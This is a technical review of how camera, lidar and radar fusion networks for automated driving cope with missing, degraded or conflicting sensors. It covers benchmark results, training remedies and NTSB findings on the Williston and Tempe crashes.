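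Most of the tests below use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one 32-beam lidar. Three scores appear repeatedly, given here out of 100. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds real objects without adding false ones, averaged over the object classes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with the errors in each object's position, size, direction, speed and other attributes. Panoptic quality (PQ) measures how well a network labels the whole scene and separates individual objects.

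### Ten ways to damage a recording

Much of the recent work builds on a test from 2024. Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, took the nuScenes recordings and damaged them in ten ways, each at three levels of severity:

| Sensor damaged | Type of damage, with the worst level |
|---|---|
| Camera | Darkness; overexposure; missing frames (60 per cent) |
| Lidar | Random loss of points (90 per cent); fewer beams (4 left of 32) |
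| Both | Fog (visibility of 50 metres); snow (70 millimetres an hour); motion blur; misalignment (3 degrees, in 60 per cent of the data); frozen frames (60 per cent) |

They ran five leading detectors, as published by their developers, on the damaged data. CMT was the most robust, followed by SparseFusion, while TransFusion and DeepInteraction did worst. Some of the explanations are convincing. TransFusion uses the lidar points alone to propose where objects might be, so damage to the lidar affects it especially badly. SparseFusion runs nearly separate camera and lidar detectors that exchange little information, which limits how far the damage can spread.

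Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute DeepInteraction's poor result to mixing the two sensors early and with equal importance. This explanation is weaker, because CMT also gives them equal importance and ranked first. CMT's training randomly left out one sensor's input, which may matter more. The five detectors differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest which design choices help but can't isolate the effect of any one.

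The benchmark's main measure, *resistance ability*, is a detector's score on damaged data divided by its score on clean data. This can mislead, as a more recent use of the test illustrates. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, used five of the ten types of damage to compare several networks. A network called UniBEV kept 76.6 per cent of its clean NDS on average and BEVFusion kept 74.9 per cent, so UniBEV looks more robust. Yet its average score on the damaged data was slightly lower, at 52.5 against 52.7. Its ratio is higher only because it started from a lower clean score. (The researchers report the highest ratio, 76.8 per cent, for a version of their own network, but the scores in their table work out at 76.3, just behind UniBEV.)

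### A sensor that sends nothing

Papers on robustness often treat three conditions as one: a sensor is missing and the network receives nothing from it, a sensor is corrupted and the network processes its bad data as usual, or two sensors send data that look healthy but contradict each other.

A missing sensor is the easiest of these to test, and the results vary greatly between networks. The table gives NDS, and its first three rows come from Essl and colleagues. The last row is for MambaFusion. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of the network's score that remains after the loss of each sensor, and the values here are calculated from those shares.

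| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 70.3 | 53.6 | 10.7 |
| UniBEV | 68.5 | 65.3 | 42.4 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 69.7 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| MambaFusion | 77.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

SB-BEVFusion is a modified BEVFusion that averages the camera and lidar features when both sensors are present and passes one sensor's features on unchanged when the other is absent. It was trained on a mixture of inputs from both sensors, from lidar alone and from camera alone. Only the layers after the encoders were retrained, yet the score with lidar alone rose from 53.6 to 69.6. The lidar features therefore already contained enough information to do much better, which suggests that BEVFusion lost so much without its camera mainly because its later layers had never been trained on lidar features alone.

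The same change helped far less with the camera alone, and UniBEV scored much higher in that case. Essl and colleagues suspect this is because of how UniBEV processes the images before it places their features on the map, but they did not test that explanation.

MambaFusion lost the least without its lidar, though NDS slightly understates the loss. It kept 80 per cent of its NDS but only 67 per cent of its mAP, so its ability to find objects fell by a third. Without the camera, it kept 88 per cent of its NDS and 85 per cent of its mAP. Its developers at Qualcomm, who produced all these figures, had hidden one modality at random during training.

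SB-BEVFusion's switch also depends on two yes-or-no values from outside the network, indicating whether each sensor is available. Essl and colleagues don't describe how to set these values when a camera is still sending images through a film of mud. In that case both values remain "yes", and the network averages good features with bad ones.

### One damaged sensor or two

Bad weather is a common cause of trouble for camera and lidar alike, so tests that damage one sensor at a time leave out an important case. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, applied heavy fog, snow and motion blur to the lidar, to the cameras and to both. The networks had trained only on clean data. For BEVFusion, which scored 68.5 mAP on clean data, the losses were:

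| Damage | Lidar only | Cameras only | The two losses added | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In every row, damaging both sensors causes a larger loss than the two separate losses added together. Redundant sensors should produce this pattern, because each one partly compensates for the other until both are damaged. The network that Ding and colleagues designed to resist such damage shows the same pattern, although it lost less than BEVFusion in all three cases with both sensors damaged. An engineer who tests each sensor separately and adds up the losses will therefore underestimate the loss when something like a snowstorm degrades both at once.

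Whether lidar or camera damage hurts more depends on the network and the type of damage. Ding and colleagues conclude that lidar damage hurts all the networks more than camera damage does, but their snow results don't fit this. Snow in the camera images hurt BEVFusion more than snow in the lidar data did. FUTR3D fell from 67.4 mAP to 61.4 with snow in the lidar data, and to 43.4 with snow in the images.

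### Worse than one sensor alone

All these losses are relative to the same network with two healthy sensors. A more demanding comparison is with a network trained without a camera. If a fused network with a bad camera scores below that network, the camera is making performance worse.

Mohan's claim that this happens rests on experiments that Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) report in *UP-Fuse*. They compared four networks for panoptic segmentation, each in a lidar-only version and a version with lidar and camera. They trained them on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. Darkness ruins much of the camera image but leaves the lidar data almost unaffected, so they didn't have to simulate the degradation. The camera stayed connected throughout.

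| Network | PQ at night, lidar only | PQ at night, lidar and camera | Effect of adding the camera at night | Effect of adding it on the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 63.1 | 60.0 | −3.1 | +3.9 |
| LCPS | 63.3 | 60.6 | −2.7 | +6.4 |
| IAL | 65.6 | 63.5 | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| UP-Fuse | 64.2 | 64.3 | +0.1 | +5.8 |

All four networks did better with the camera on the standard test, but at night three of them would have done better without it. Most of the loss was on separate objects such as cars and pedestrians, which matter more than continuous surfaces such as road because a car has to avoid hitting them. Panoptic-FusionNet's score fell by 5.1 points for objects and 1.1 points for surfaces.

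A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a second sensor can do harm. Suppose each sensor gives a cell of the map a value between 0 and 1 for how much the cell resembles a car. A lidar-only network reports a car when the lidar value exceeds 0.5. A fused network has learned to report a car when the two sensors' values add up to more than 1.

| Cell | Lidar | Camera | Lidar-only network | Fused network |
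|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant car by day | 0.4 | 0.9 | Misses it | Finds it |
| Nearby car at night | 0.8 | 0.1 | Finds it | Misses it |
| Empty road with headlight glare | 0.2 | 0.9 | Correctly reports nothing | Reports a car |

The fused network is better by day because it can detect a car with less evidence from the lidar when the camera supplies the rest. At night the camera supplies little, and the network treats the low camera reading as evidence that no car is there. A network with thousands of features per scene can fail in the same way.

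In a separate test, Mohan and colleagues withheld the camera images altogether, after retraining all the networks with examples in which the camera had dropped out. Panoptic-FusionNet, LCPS and IAL still scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below their own lidar-only versions, and UP-Fuse scored 1.2 points below its own. If designers want a car to perform as well as a lidar-only car when its camera fails, they may therefore have to install a lidar-only network as well and switch to it.

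Misalignment can have the same effect. Rotating the assumed position of the cameras relative to the lidar by 5 degrees lowered IAL's score by 8.3 points to about 72, well below its lidar-only version's 77.0. UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points and stayed just above its lidar-only version.

The evidence is limited by its small sample of fifteen scenes, which contain no buses, traffic cones or two other classes of object. The night-time losses are also only 2 to 3 points, and the researchers who ran the comparison built the network that performed best. No sensible manufacturer would train a car only on daytime scenes, so the experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar damage in general than about night driving.

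Other results show that some fused networks still outperform a lidar-only detector when their camera images are noisy. In a table of mAP scores that Narayanan and colleagues compiled, TransFusion and BEVFusion scored between 64.3 and 65.8 with three types of camera noise, while CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, scored 59.3 with clean data. FUTR3D scored between 55.0 and 57.6, below CenterPoint. This comparison is looser because CenterPoint is a different detector, not the lidar-only version of any of the three. Together, the two sets of results support the claim that a damaged sensor can make a fused network perform worse than one sound sensor would alone, but they also show that some networks avoid this for some types of damage.

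### Two plausible pictures that contradict each other

Noise, fog and darkness leave traces in the data that a network could in principle learn to recognise, but a silent fault may leave none. If a camera repeats an old frame, for example, the image is sharp even though the car ahead is no longer where the image shows it. The network can detect the problem only by comparing the image with the lidar data or with earlier frames.

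MultiCorrupt's frozen frames and misalignment come closest to this condition. At the worst level of misalignment, a 3-degree rotation shifts an object 40 metres away by about 2.1 metres, roughly the width of a car, while both sensors produce clean data. Essl and colleagues found that BEVFusion's NDS fell from 70.3 to 42.4 at this level, and to 46.8 with the most frozen frames. Both drops are larger than the one caused by motion blur, although the "worst" level may not be equally severe for each type of damage.

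SB-BEVFusion scored 44.1 at the worst level of misalignment, compared with 69.6 when it had no camera at all. The network may have done better under misalignment if it had ignored its camera, but these scores don't establish that, because MultiCorrupt counts misalignment as damage to both sensors. If the procedure also turned the lidar points away from the true positions of the objects, lidar alone would also have scored below 69.6 under misalignment.

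A score such as NDS also does not show how the network handles an individual conflict. When camera and lidar put the same car at positions 2 metres apart, the network might report it at one position, at the other, in between, twice or not at all. These outcomes all reduce the score, but they have different consequences for the planner. The studies discussed here report averages over thousands of frames and do not count how often each outcome occurs. They also do not test direct contradictions, such as a pedestrian who appears in the lidar data but is absent from an otherwise normal image.

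In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attacks on the camera images and three on the radar data, always leaving the other sensor intact. Seven of the camera attacks blur the image. The eighth imitates an extra lens in front of the camera, which enlarges or shrinks part of the picture. A car that looks twice as large seems much closer, while the radar still measures its true distance.

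Zhou and colleagues tested five networks that fuse camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. Moderate attacks on the camera severely degraded performance on both tasks. Attacks on the radar had smaller effects, especially on object detection. They attribute this partly to the networks' strong dependence on camera features, which are much denser than radar data, and partly to the filtering that networks commonly apply to radar readings.

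The radar attacks had only a small effect, but a network that hardly changes its output when its radar is wrong may be making little use of the radar. The camera results support this, because the radar was intact in all of those tests and did not prevent the severe losses. Radar can measure distance in fog that blinds a camera, but this helps a car only if its network uses the measurement.

### From detection to driving

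Detection scores on recorded data can't show how a network's errors affect its driving, because the recording continues unchanged whatever the network does. Missing a car in one frame may not matter if the network finds it in the next, but a small steering error may lead to a larger one. A *closed-loop* test can show these effects because the network drives a simulated car, and each decision changes what the sensors receive next.

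Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. They used 36 routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, in the driving simulator CARLA. On each route they damaged the camera, the lidar or both, choosing faults at random from eight types for the camera, such as mud, glare and low light, and five for the lidar, such as a blocked sector. Each fault lasted the whole route. The networks output a short series of points for the car to follow.

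The *driving score* multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The researchers averaged it over three runs:

| Network | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Fusion with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser (fusion by attention) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
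| VG-SAF (the researchers' own) | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF estimates how unreliable each part of the camera and lidar data is and gives the unreliable parts less weight. It scored highest in all three conditions, but scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so the size of its lead over TransFuser is uncertain. Its training also included the same thirteen types of fault as the test, an advantage it would not have on the road, although the test routes were new and some of the test faults were more severe.

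With a damaged camera, TransFuser mostly kept going but drove badly. It completed 85 per cent of its route on average, with an infraction factor of 0.40. The driving score combines these two measures, so a car that stopped when its camera failed might have scored lower for completing less of the route, even though stopping would probably have been better for its passengers.

With a damaged camera and a healthy lidar, fusion with equal weights scored only 14.7, compared with 18.4 for the camera-only network. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so it does not prove that the lidar made things worse, but adding the healthy sensor brought no measurable benefit.

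The experiment does not test whether a lidar-only car would have beaten the fused ones when the camera was damaged, because the lidar-only network drove only with damaged lidar. The comparison also covers only the three damaged conditions, so readers can rank the networks but can't tell how much worse each one drove than it would have with clean sensors.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether VG-SAF's estimate of unreliability responded to each type of fault. For twelve of the thirteen, it rose to at least 3.2 times its normal value. For the thirteenth, a shift in the camera's colours, it rose to only 1.1 times, so the network gave the image almost the same weight as before. The shifts were mild, and the researchers did not establish whether they affected the driving. But neither lidar nor radar can check colour, and the lidar-only car, which could not see traffic lights, often ran red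 ones.

### How simulated damage differs from real faults

Apart from the night scenes, researchers simulated all the damage in these experiments with software. They could therefore repeat each test exactly on every network, which they could not do with real mud, but the results may not hold for real damage.

The averages do not measure how often a network will fail on the road. MultiCorrupt's overall score weights each type of damage equally, so heavy snow counts as much as a missing camera frame. A manufacturer would have to weight the results by how common each fault is in its own cars, and the benchmark does not include that data. The severity levels are also arbitrary. A network that loses 20 points from "level 3" fog and 10 from "level 3" blur is not necessarily more vulnerable to fog, since the fog may simply be more extreme than the blur.

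Simulated faults also behave differently from real ones over time. MultiCorrupt drops camera frames independently and at random, so a network that remembers earlier frames can often fill the gap. But a camera with a broken connector may send nothing for the rest of the journey. Real dirt builds up slowly, and rain may wash part of it away. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may differ from their simulated ones in appearance, duration and distribution across the image.

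When weather affects two sensors, the simulation also has to get the relationship between its effects on them right. Beemelmanns and colleagues derived the fog in the images from the lidar fog settings, so that both represent the same visibility. Ding and colleagues matched only the level of severity, giving both sensors "heavy" fog, and took the lidar and camera versions from separate collections. Damaging both sensors together lowers performance by more than the sum of the losses from damaging each alone, so an error in this relationship could change the result considerably.

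It isn't clear whether simulations make networks look better or worse than they are. Some of the simulated damage is more extreme than most cars will experience, such as a lidar with 4 of its 32 beams left. But a network may also learn to recognise the artificial look of simulated mud and then fail to recognise real mud. The results also come from road scenes, mostly from a single collection, so they are weak evidence about a robot arm whose camera and touch sensors give conflicting readings about whether it is holding a cup.

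## Why do trained networks come to depend on one sensor, and what reduces it?

Training changes a network's parameters only while the network makes mistakes. If lidar data alone can remove most of the mistakes on clean recordings, the camera encoder stops improving before it has learned much, a process researchers call *modality competition*. The finished network scores well on clean data, but its camera encoder can do little to compensate when the lidar degrades.

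### A worked example

Suppose a network should output 1 when a car is present. For a typical car, the lidar gives a signal of 1 and the camera a fainter signal of 0.5. The network multiplies each signal by a weight, *a* for the lidar and *b* for the camera, and adds the results:

output = *a* × 1 + *b* × 0.5

Both weights start at 0. At each step, training raises each weight by 0.4 times its *gradient*, which here is the remaining error multiplied by that sensor's signal. The lidar's weight therefore grows twice as fast as the camera's, and the lidar's contribution to the output grows four times as fast.

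| After step | Lidar's contribution | Camera's contribution | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

With a weight of 2, the camera alone could have produced the correct output, but its weight stops at 0.4 because no error remains. If the lidar later sends nothing, the output is 0.2, so a detector that reports a car above 0.5 will miss it. Training on clean data never penalises this weakness, because the lidar works in every example.

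The imbalance is greater in a deeper network, where each signal passes through one weight in its encoder and a second where the signals combine. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a path that is already strong grows faster. If all four weights start at 0.1 and the steps are very small, the lidar ends up contributing 0.95 and the camera 0.05. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives the same mechanism for networks that combine text and images. The weaker encoder's gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so it vanishes once the stronger input has removed that error.

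### From video clips to lidar

In an early demonstration, *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) trained networks to recognise human actions in video clips. A network that used only the images was right 72.6 per cent of the time, but adding the soundtrack lowered this to 71.4 per cent. The joint network could have matched the simpler one by giving the sound a weight of zero, but training did not produce that solution.

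Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Networks overfit to sound and images at different rates, so a single training schedule suited neither. When they weighted the training signals by how well each carried over to new clips, accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed a different explanation in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. Under their *greedy learner hypothesis*, a joint network relies on whichever input it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. They trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour and depth images, then blocked the exchange of information between its two halves. The colour half lost 63 per cent of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth half lost only 1 per cent without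 colour.

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced the term and proved that, in a simplified network that combines its inputs late, joint training leaves some encoders without the features they need. In their proof, the winning modality is the one that happens to correlate better with its encoder's random starting weights. A network may therefore come to depend on a sensor partly by chance.

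Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, found a severe imbalance between camera and lidar in a car's detector. The network proposes some candidate objects from camera images and others from lidar points. Training matches each real object to the candidate that fits it best, and only that candidate learns to fit the object's position. Lidar candidates were matched 37.5 times as often as camera candidates. On their own, the lidar candidates scored 67.8 mAP and the camera candidates 18.4.

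Competition does not explain that whole gap, because a camera can't measure distance directly. Even in clear daylight, the camera candidates misjudged distance by 1.8 metres on average. But the camera detector outlined objects in the image more accurately than the lidar detector did, so the images contained useful information that the fused network didn't use.

An obvious remedy is to slow down learning from the dominant input or speed up learning from the other. *MILES* (2025), for example, adjusts a separate learning rate for each modality. Three papers from 2026 question how far such balancing can go:

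- *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a network first learns from one modality alone and keeps a lasting bias towards it. Adjusting the gradients cannot fully remove that bias.
- *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that balancing improves the weaker encoder but does not correct how much the finished network depends on each input.
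- *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) points out that most methods measure the imbalance from the joint network's own gradients, losses or predictions, which the dominant modality has already distorted.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces part of a network's dependence on one sensor to the layers that combine the inputs, where single units respond to features from several modalities and so entangle them. Improving weak encoders might therefore not be enough on its own.

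### Copying the last movement

A related fault affects networks that learn to drive by imitating recorded human drivers. These networks often receive the car's speed or recent path as well as camera images. Drivers seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so recent motion predicts the next action very well.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and learns from a recording of a driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light and then moves off. The rule "repeat the last action" gets 299 of the 300 decisions right, missing only the one to move off. A network that learned this rule would score 99.7 per cent on the recording, but on the road it would stop at the light and never leave. Researchers call this the *inertia problem*.

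*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the general fault, in which a network responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause. The researchers added a number showing the previous action to the screens of Atari video games, and networks trained on those screens played worse. They also note that a car's past path contains valuable information for driving, so deleting it has a drawback.

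Removing the speed reading may not help either, because a network that receives several past frames can infer the previous action from the images. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. Its method uses only recordings, whereas the 2019 method also required trying actions in the environment.

Other researchers have changed what the network is trained to predict. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an earlier remedy in which the network also predicts the car's speed, and proposes learning the causes of the driver's actions instead. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) uses the change from the previous action as a training target. Copying then amounts to predicting no change, which is wrong when the action should change, such as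 when the light turns green. The paper reports better results than earlier solutions. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes inertia to biased data, which suggests that recording more ordinary driving would not fix it.

### Hiding a sensor during training

*Modality dropout* hides one modality at random during training, so that the network has to work with the other. In the worked example, if training hides the lidar in a quarter of the examples and the camera in another quarter, the average squared error is smallest when each sensor contributes 0.6, which is enough to report the car from either sensor alone. With both working, the output is 1.2 instead of 1, so the network loses some accuracy on clean data. A larger network can avoid most of this loss by learning to recognise a blank input and process the other one differently.

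Dropout seems to work well when a sensor disappears. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of several detectors after the complete loss of lidar. TransFusion and SparseFusion fell to 0 mAP, while CMT, which was trained with dropout, fell from 70.3 to 38.3. These detectors also differ in design, so SB-BEVFusion, the retrained version of BEVFusion, gives a closer comparison. Retraining greatly improved its performance with lidar alone and lowered its NDS on clean data by only 0.6 points.

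Dropout training does not prepare a network for a sensor that is present but wrong. Suppose the lidar in the example reports −1, strong evidence of an empty road, while the camera correctly reports a car. After dropout training, the output is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and the network misses the car. A larger network can learn to use the camera when the lidar input is blank, because its training contained many blank inputs. But whenever both inputs were present, they described the same scene, so training never rewarded the network for detecting a contradiction.

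Designers could add conflicting readings to the training data, for instance by pairing lidar points with a camera image from another moment. The network would learn which sensor to follow only if something in the data showed which one was wrong. Otherwise it could at best learn to favour the sensor that was right more often in training, or to report uncertainty.

A degraded sensor falls between a missing one and one that contradicts the others, and the CCF experiments suggest that sensor dropout does little to prepare a network for it. Wu and colleagues trained on clear daytime scenes and tested in real rain, at night and in another city. Compared with blanking out patches of the camera image alone, hiding one sensor entirely during training raised mAP by only 0.1 points in each condition. Hiding complementary patches, so that each part of the scene was visible to either the camera or the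 lidar but not both, raised it by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With complementary patches, the network had to choose between the sensors separately for each part of the scene. Like dropout, however, this training includes no contradictory readings, because a blank patch is only missing data.

### A separate branch for each sensor

Another approach keeps a complete detector for each sensor alongside the fused one. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) has camera, lidar and fusion branches. For each candidate object, a *router* chooses one branch based on the camera and lidar features around the object and a summary of scene-wide conditions, such as weather and light. A bad camera then can't affect the detection of an object that the router has assigned to the lidar branch.

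The researchers trained the branches first, then the scene summary, and finally the router. To train the router, they degraded or removed one sensor and set the other sensor's branch as the correct choice. Training everything at once gave 65.7 mAP on clean data, compared with 71.1 for training in stages. Three branches without a router gave 52.4, compared with 70.7 for a single fusion branch.

SARFusion therefore lost no accuracy on clean data. In simulated fog it scored 69.2 mAP, 7.8 points above the best competitor, though its lead in snow was only 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the network only in tests on clean data, so it is unclear how much of the gain in fog came from routing and how much from training on degraded examples. They also do not report the running time, which matters because a car has to process each frame before the next one arrives.

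### Weights from estimated uncertainty

A network can instead estimate how uncertain each sensor's evidence is and give uncertain evidence less weight. This resembles inverse-variance weighting, except that the network supplies the variances. A common way to train such an estimate is to have the network output a variance *v* and to minimise

*e*²/*v* + log *v*,

where *e* is the actual error. Setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives *v* = *e*². Over many examples, the network therefore learns to state the average squared error that it made on similar training data. For a fault unlike anything in the training data, it has no such average to draw on, and its stated variance may be far too small.

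Underestimating a sensor's error can make the fused estimate much worse. Suppose a lidar and a camera both measure a distance, and the network estimates a standard error of 0.5 metres for each. If an unfamiliar fault has raised the camera's true error to 5 metres, weighting them equally gives a fused error of about 2.5 metres, five times that of the lidar alone. With the correct variances, the camera would get a weight of 1 per cent.

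Checking the network's confidence on ordinary data may not reveal the problem. A network is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 per cent of the detections it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. Suppose it makes 1,000 detections at that confidence, 20 of them from a dirty camera. If 4 of those 20 and 796 of the other 980 are right, the total is 800. The network is then perfectly calibrated on average but badly overconfident when the camera is dirty.

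CCF includes a learned weight of this type, which combines a distance estimate from the image with one from the lidar points. Adding this component alone raised mAP by 0.4 points in rain but lowered it by 1.1 at night. The weight had been trained only on daytime scenes, but the test does not separate the weight's effect from that of the extra lidar information. When training also hid complementary patches, the component raised mAP at night by 0.7 points. VG-SAF, the driving network in Tao and colleagues' closed-loop study, estimated uncertainty well for most faults, but its estimate barely changed when the camera's colours shifted, even though its training had included that fault.

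A single reliability figure for each sensor would also be too crude, because reliability varies with the type of object and its distance. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets. The camera alone detected 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, nearly six times the rate for trucks. Detections by the camera alone were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range in which designers usually rely on lidar. Cao and colleagues built these patterns into a map of sensor reliability and added it to four existing detectors. Such a map can correct a general bias, but it is based on past averages, so it can't detect a new problem such as mud on the camera.

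### Repairing the data before fusion

Thai and colleagues leave the original detector unchanged and add small modules that correct the camera and lidar features before the detector combines them. For the camera, the corrected features are

*C*′ = *C* + *γR*(*C*),

where *C* stands for the original features, *R* computes a correction and *γ* sets its strength. Since *γ* starts at zero, the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training on damaged data then adjusts only the added modules, using the detector's mistakes as its guide.

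On 20 types of simulated damage to KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, this repair raised one detector's average precision for cars from 73.7 to 77.0. The score on clean data rose by 0.1 points, and processing took 3.5 milliseconds longer per frame. The largest gains came in bad weather. In snow, average precision rose from 34.6 to 54.7. RoboFusion, a detector designed and trained for robustness, scored higher on the same benchmark, averaging 81.7.

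The benefit was smaller for MoME, a detector that already routes objects among camera, lidar and joint branches. Repair raised its average score on damaged nuScenes data by 1.0 point, with gains on 11 of 21 types of damage, but lowered its score on clean data by 0.5 points. With the lidar absent, the score fell slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1, because the modules had no lidar evidence to repair. Repair also leaves the detector's dependence on each sensor unchanged, because it does not alter the fusion layers.

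### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

Few of these studies report separate results for faults that were included in training and faults that were not. Thai and colleagues trained one camera module on 12 families of image damage at the three mildest levels and tested it at all five levels, but they give no separate results for types of damage absent from training. Zhao and colleagues do not say which degradations they used to train the router. A large gain on either benchmark may therefore come partly from training on similar damage.

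The CCF results allow a rougher comparison, because the researchers trained the same design on two sets of scenes. The scores are in mAP:

| Network and training data | Clear days in Singapore | Rain | Night | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, clear days in Singapore | 68.4 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 47.4 |
| CCF, clear days in Singapore | 68.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 50.6 |
| CCF, full nuScenes training set | 73.6 | 72.9 | 46.9 | 73.6 |

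The redesign added 2.8 points in rain, and the broader training data added another 28.2. Familiarity with rain can't explain all of the second gain, because the full set also contains more scenes and a second city, and the Boston score rose by 23 points. The night score hardly changed, which suggests that darkness removes information that training can't restore. Night scores are also low because three of the ten object classes don't occur in the night scenes but still count in the average. On this evidence, varied training data helps more than any of the remedies, but it can't cover every fault.

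A network with separate branches can fail badly. When Thai and colleagues tested MoME under simulated crosstalk, in which interference adds stray points to the lidar data, its score fell from 71.2 mAP to 10.8, far below the 42.4 it scored with no lidar at all. That test used the second of five severity levels. BEVFusion, which has no router, lost only about 1 point on average across all five. Thai and colleagues do not explain MoME's collapse. Its router may have failed to detect the bad data, or the fault may lie elsewhere in the detector.

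## What has gone wrong in automated cars, and would fewer sensors be safer?

An automated car's software has to detect an object, predict where it is going and decide whether to brake. It can get the prediction or the decision wrong even when the sensors are working. In the crashes at Williston, Tempe and San Francisco, the systems failed at different points in this process.

### Williston: a truck crossing the road

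On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles an hour near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed the car's driver. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the speed, was on. Each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car neither braked nor sounded a collision warning.

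It had a forward camera and a radar. The NTSB explains that when the camera detected an object in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the automatic brakes would act only if the radar detected it too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, describes a broader rule in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), under which the system would brake automatically only if both sensors agreed.

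Neither the camera's software nor the radar's was suited to a trailer seen from the side. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large collection of images taken from behind. The radar system was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the truck was crossing the car's path. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it does not help with an object that both handle badly.

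It is harder to say whether sensing or fusion failed. The recorded data contain no sign that the system detected the truck, and the images recovered from the camera came from an earlier event. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. If it did so here, the radar received an echo and its software discarded it, but the crash data cannot confirm this.

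The limitation was common at the time. NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a target crossing ahead. No manufacturer or supplier it surveyed said its systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting the car's driver disengage from driving for so long.

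Later in 2016 Tesla changed its software so that the car could brake on radar evidence without confirmation from the camera. In 2021 the company began to phase out radar.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose track kept restarting

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's investigation reconstructed what the software made of her:

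| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
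| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

An automated car's software uses an object's earlier positions to predict where it will go. Someone crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second moves 5.6 metres in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. But whenever Uber's software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old classification, so it treated her as a new object with no known movement. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

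The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres.

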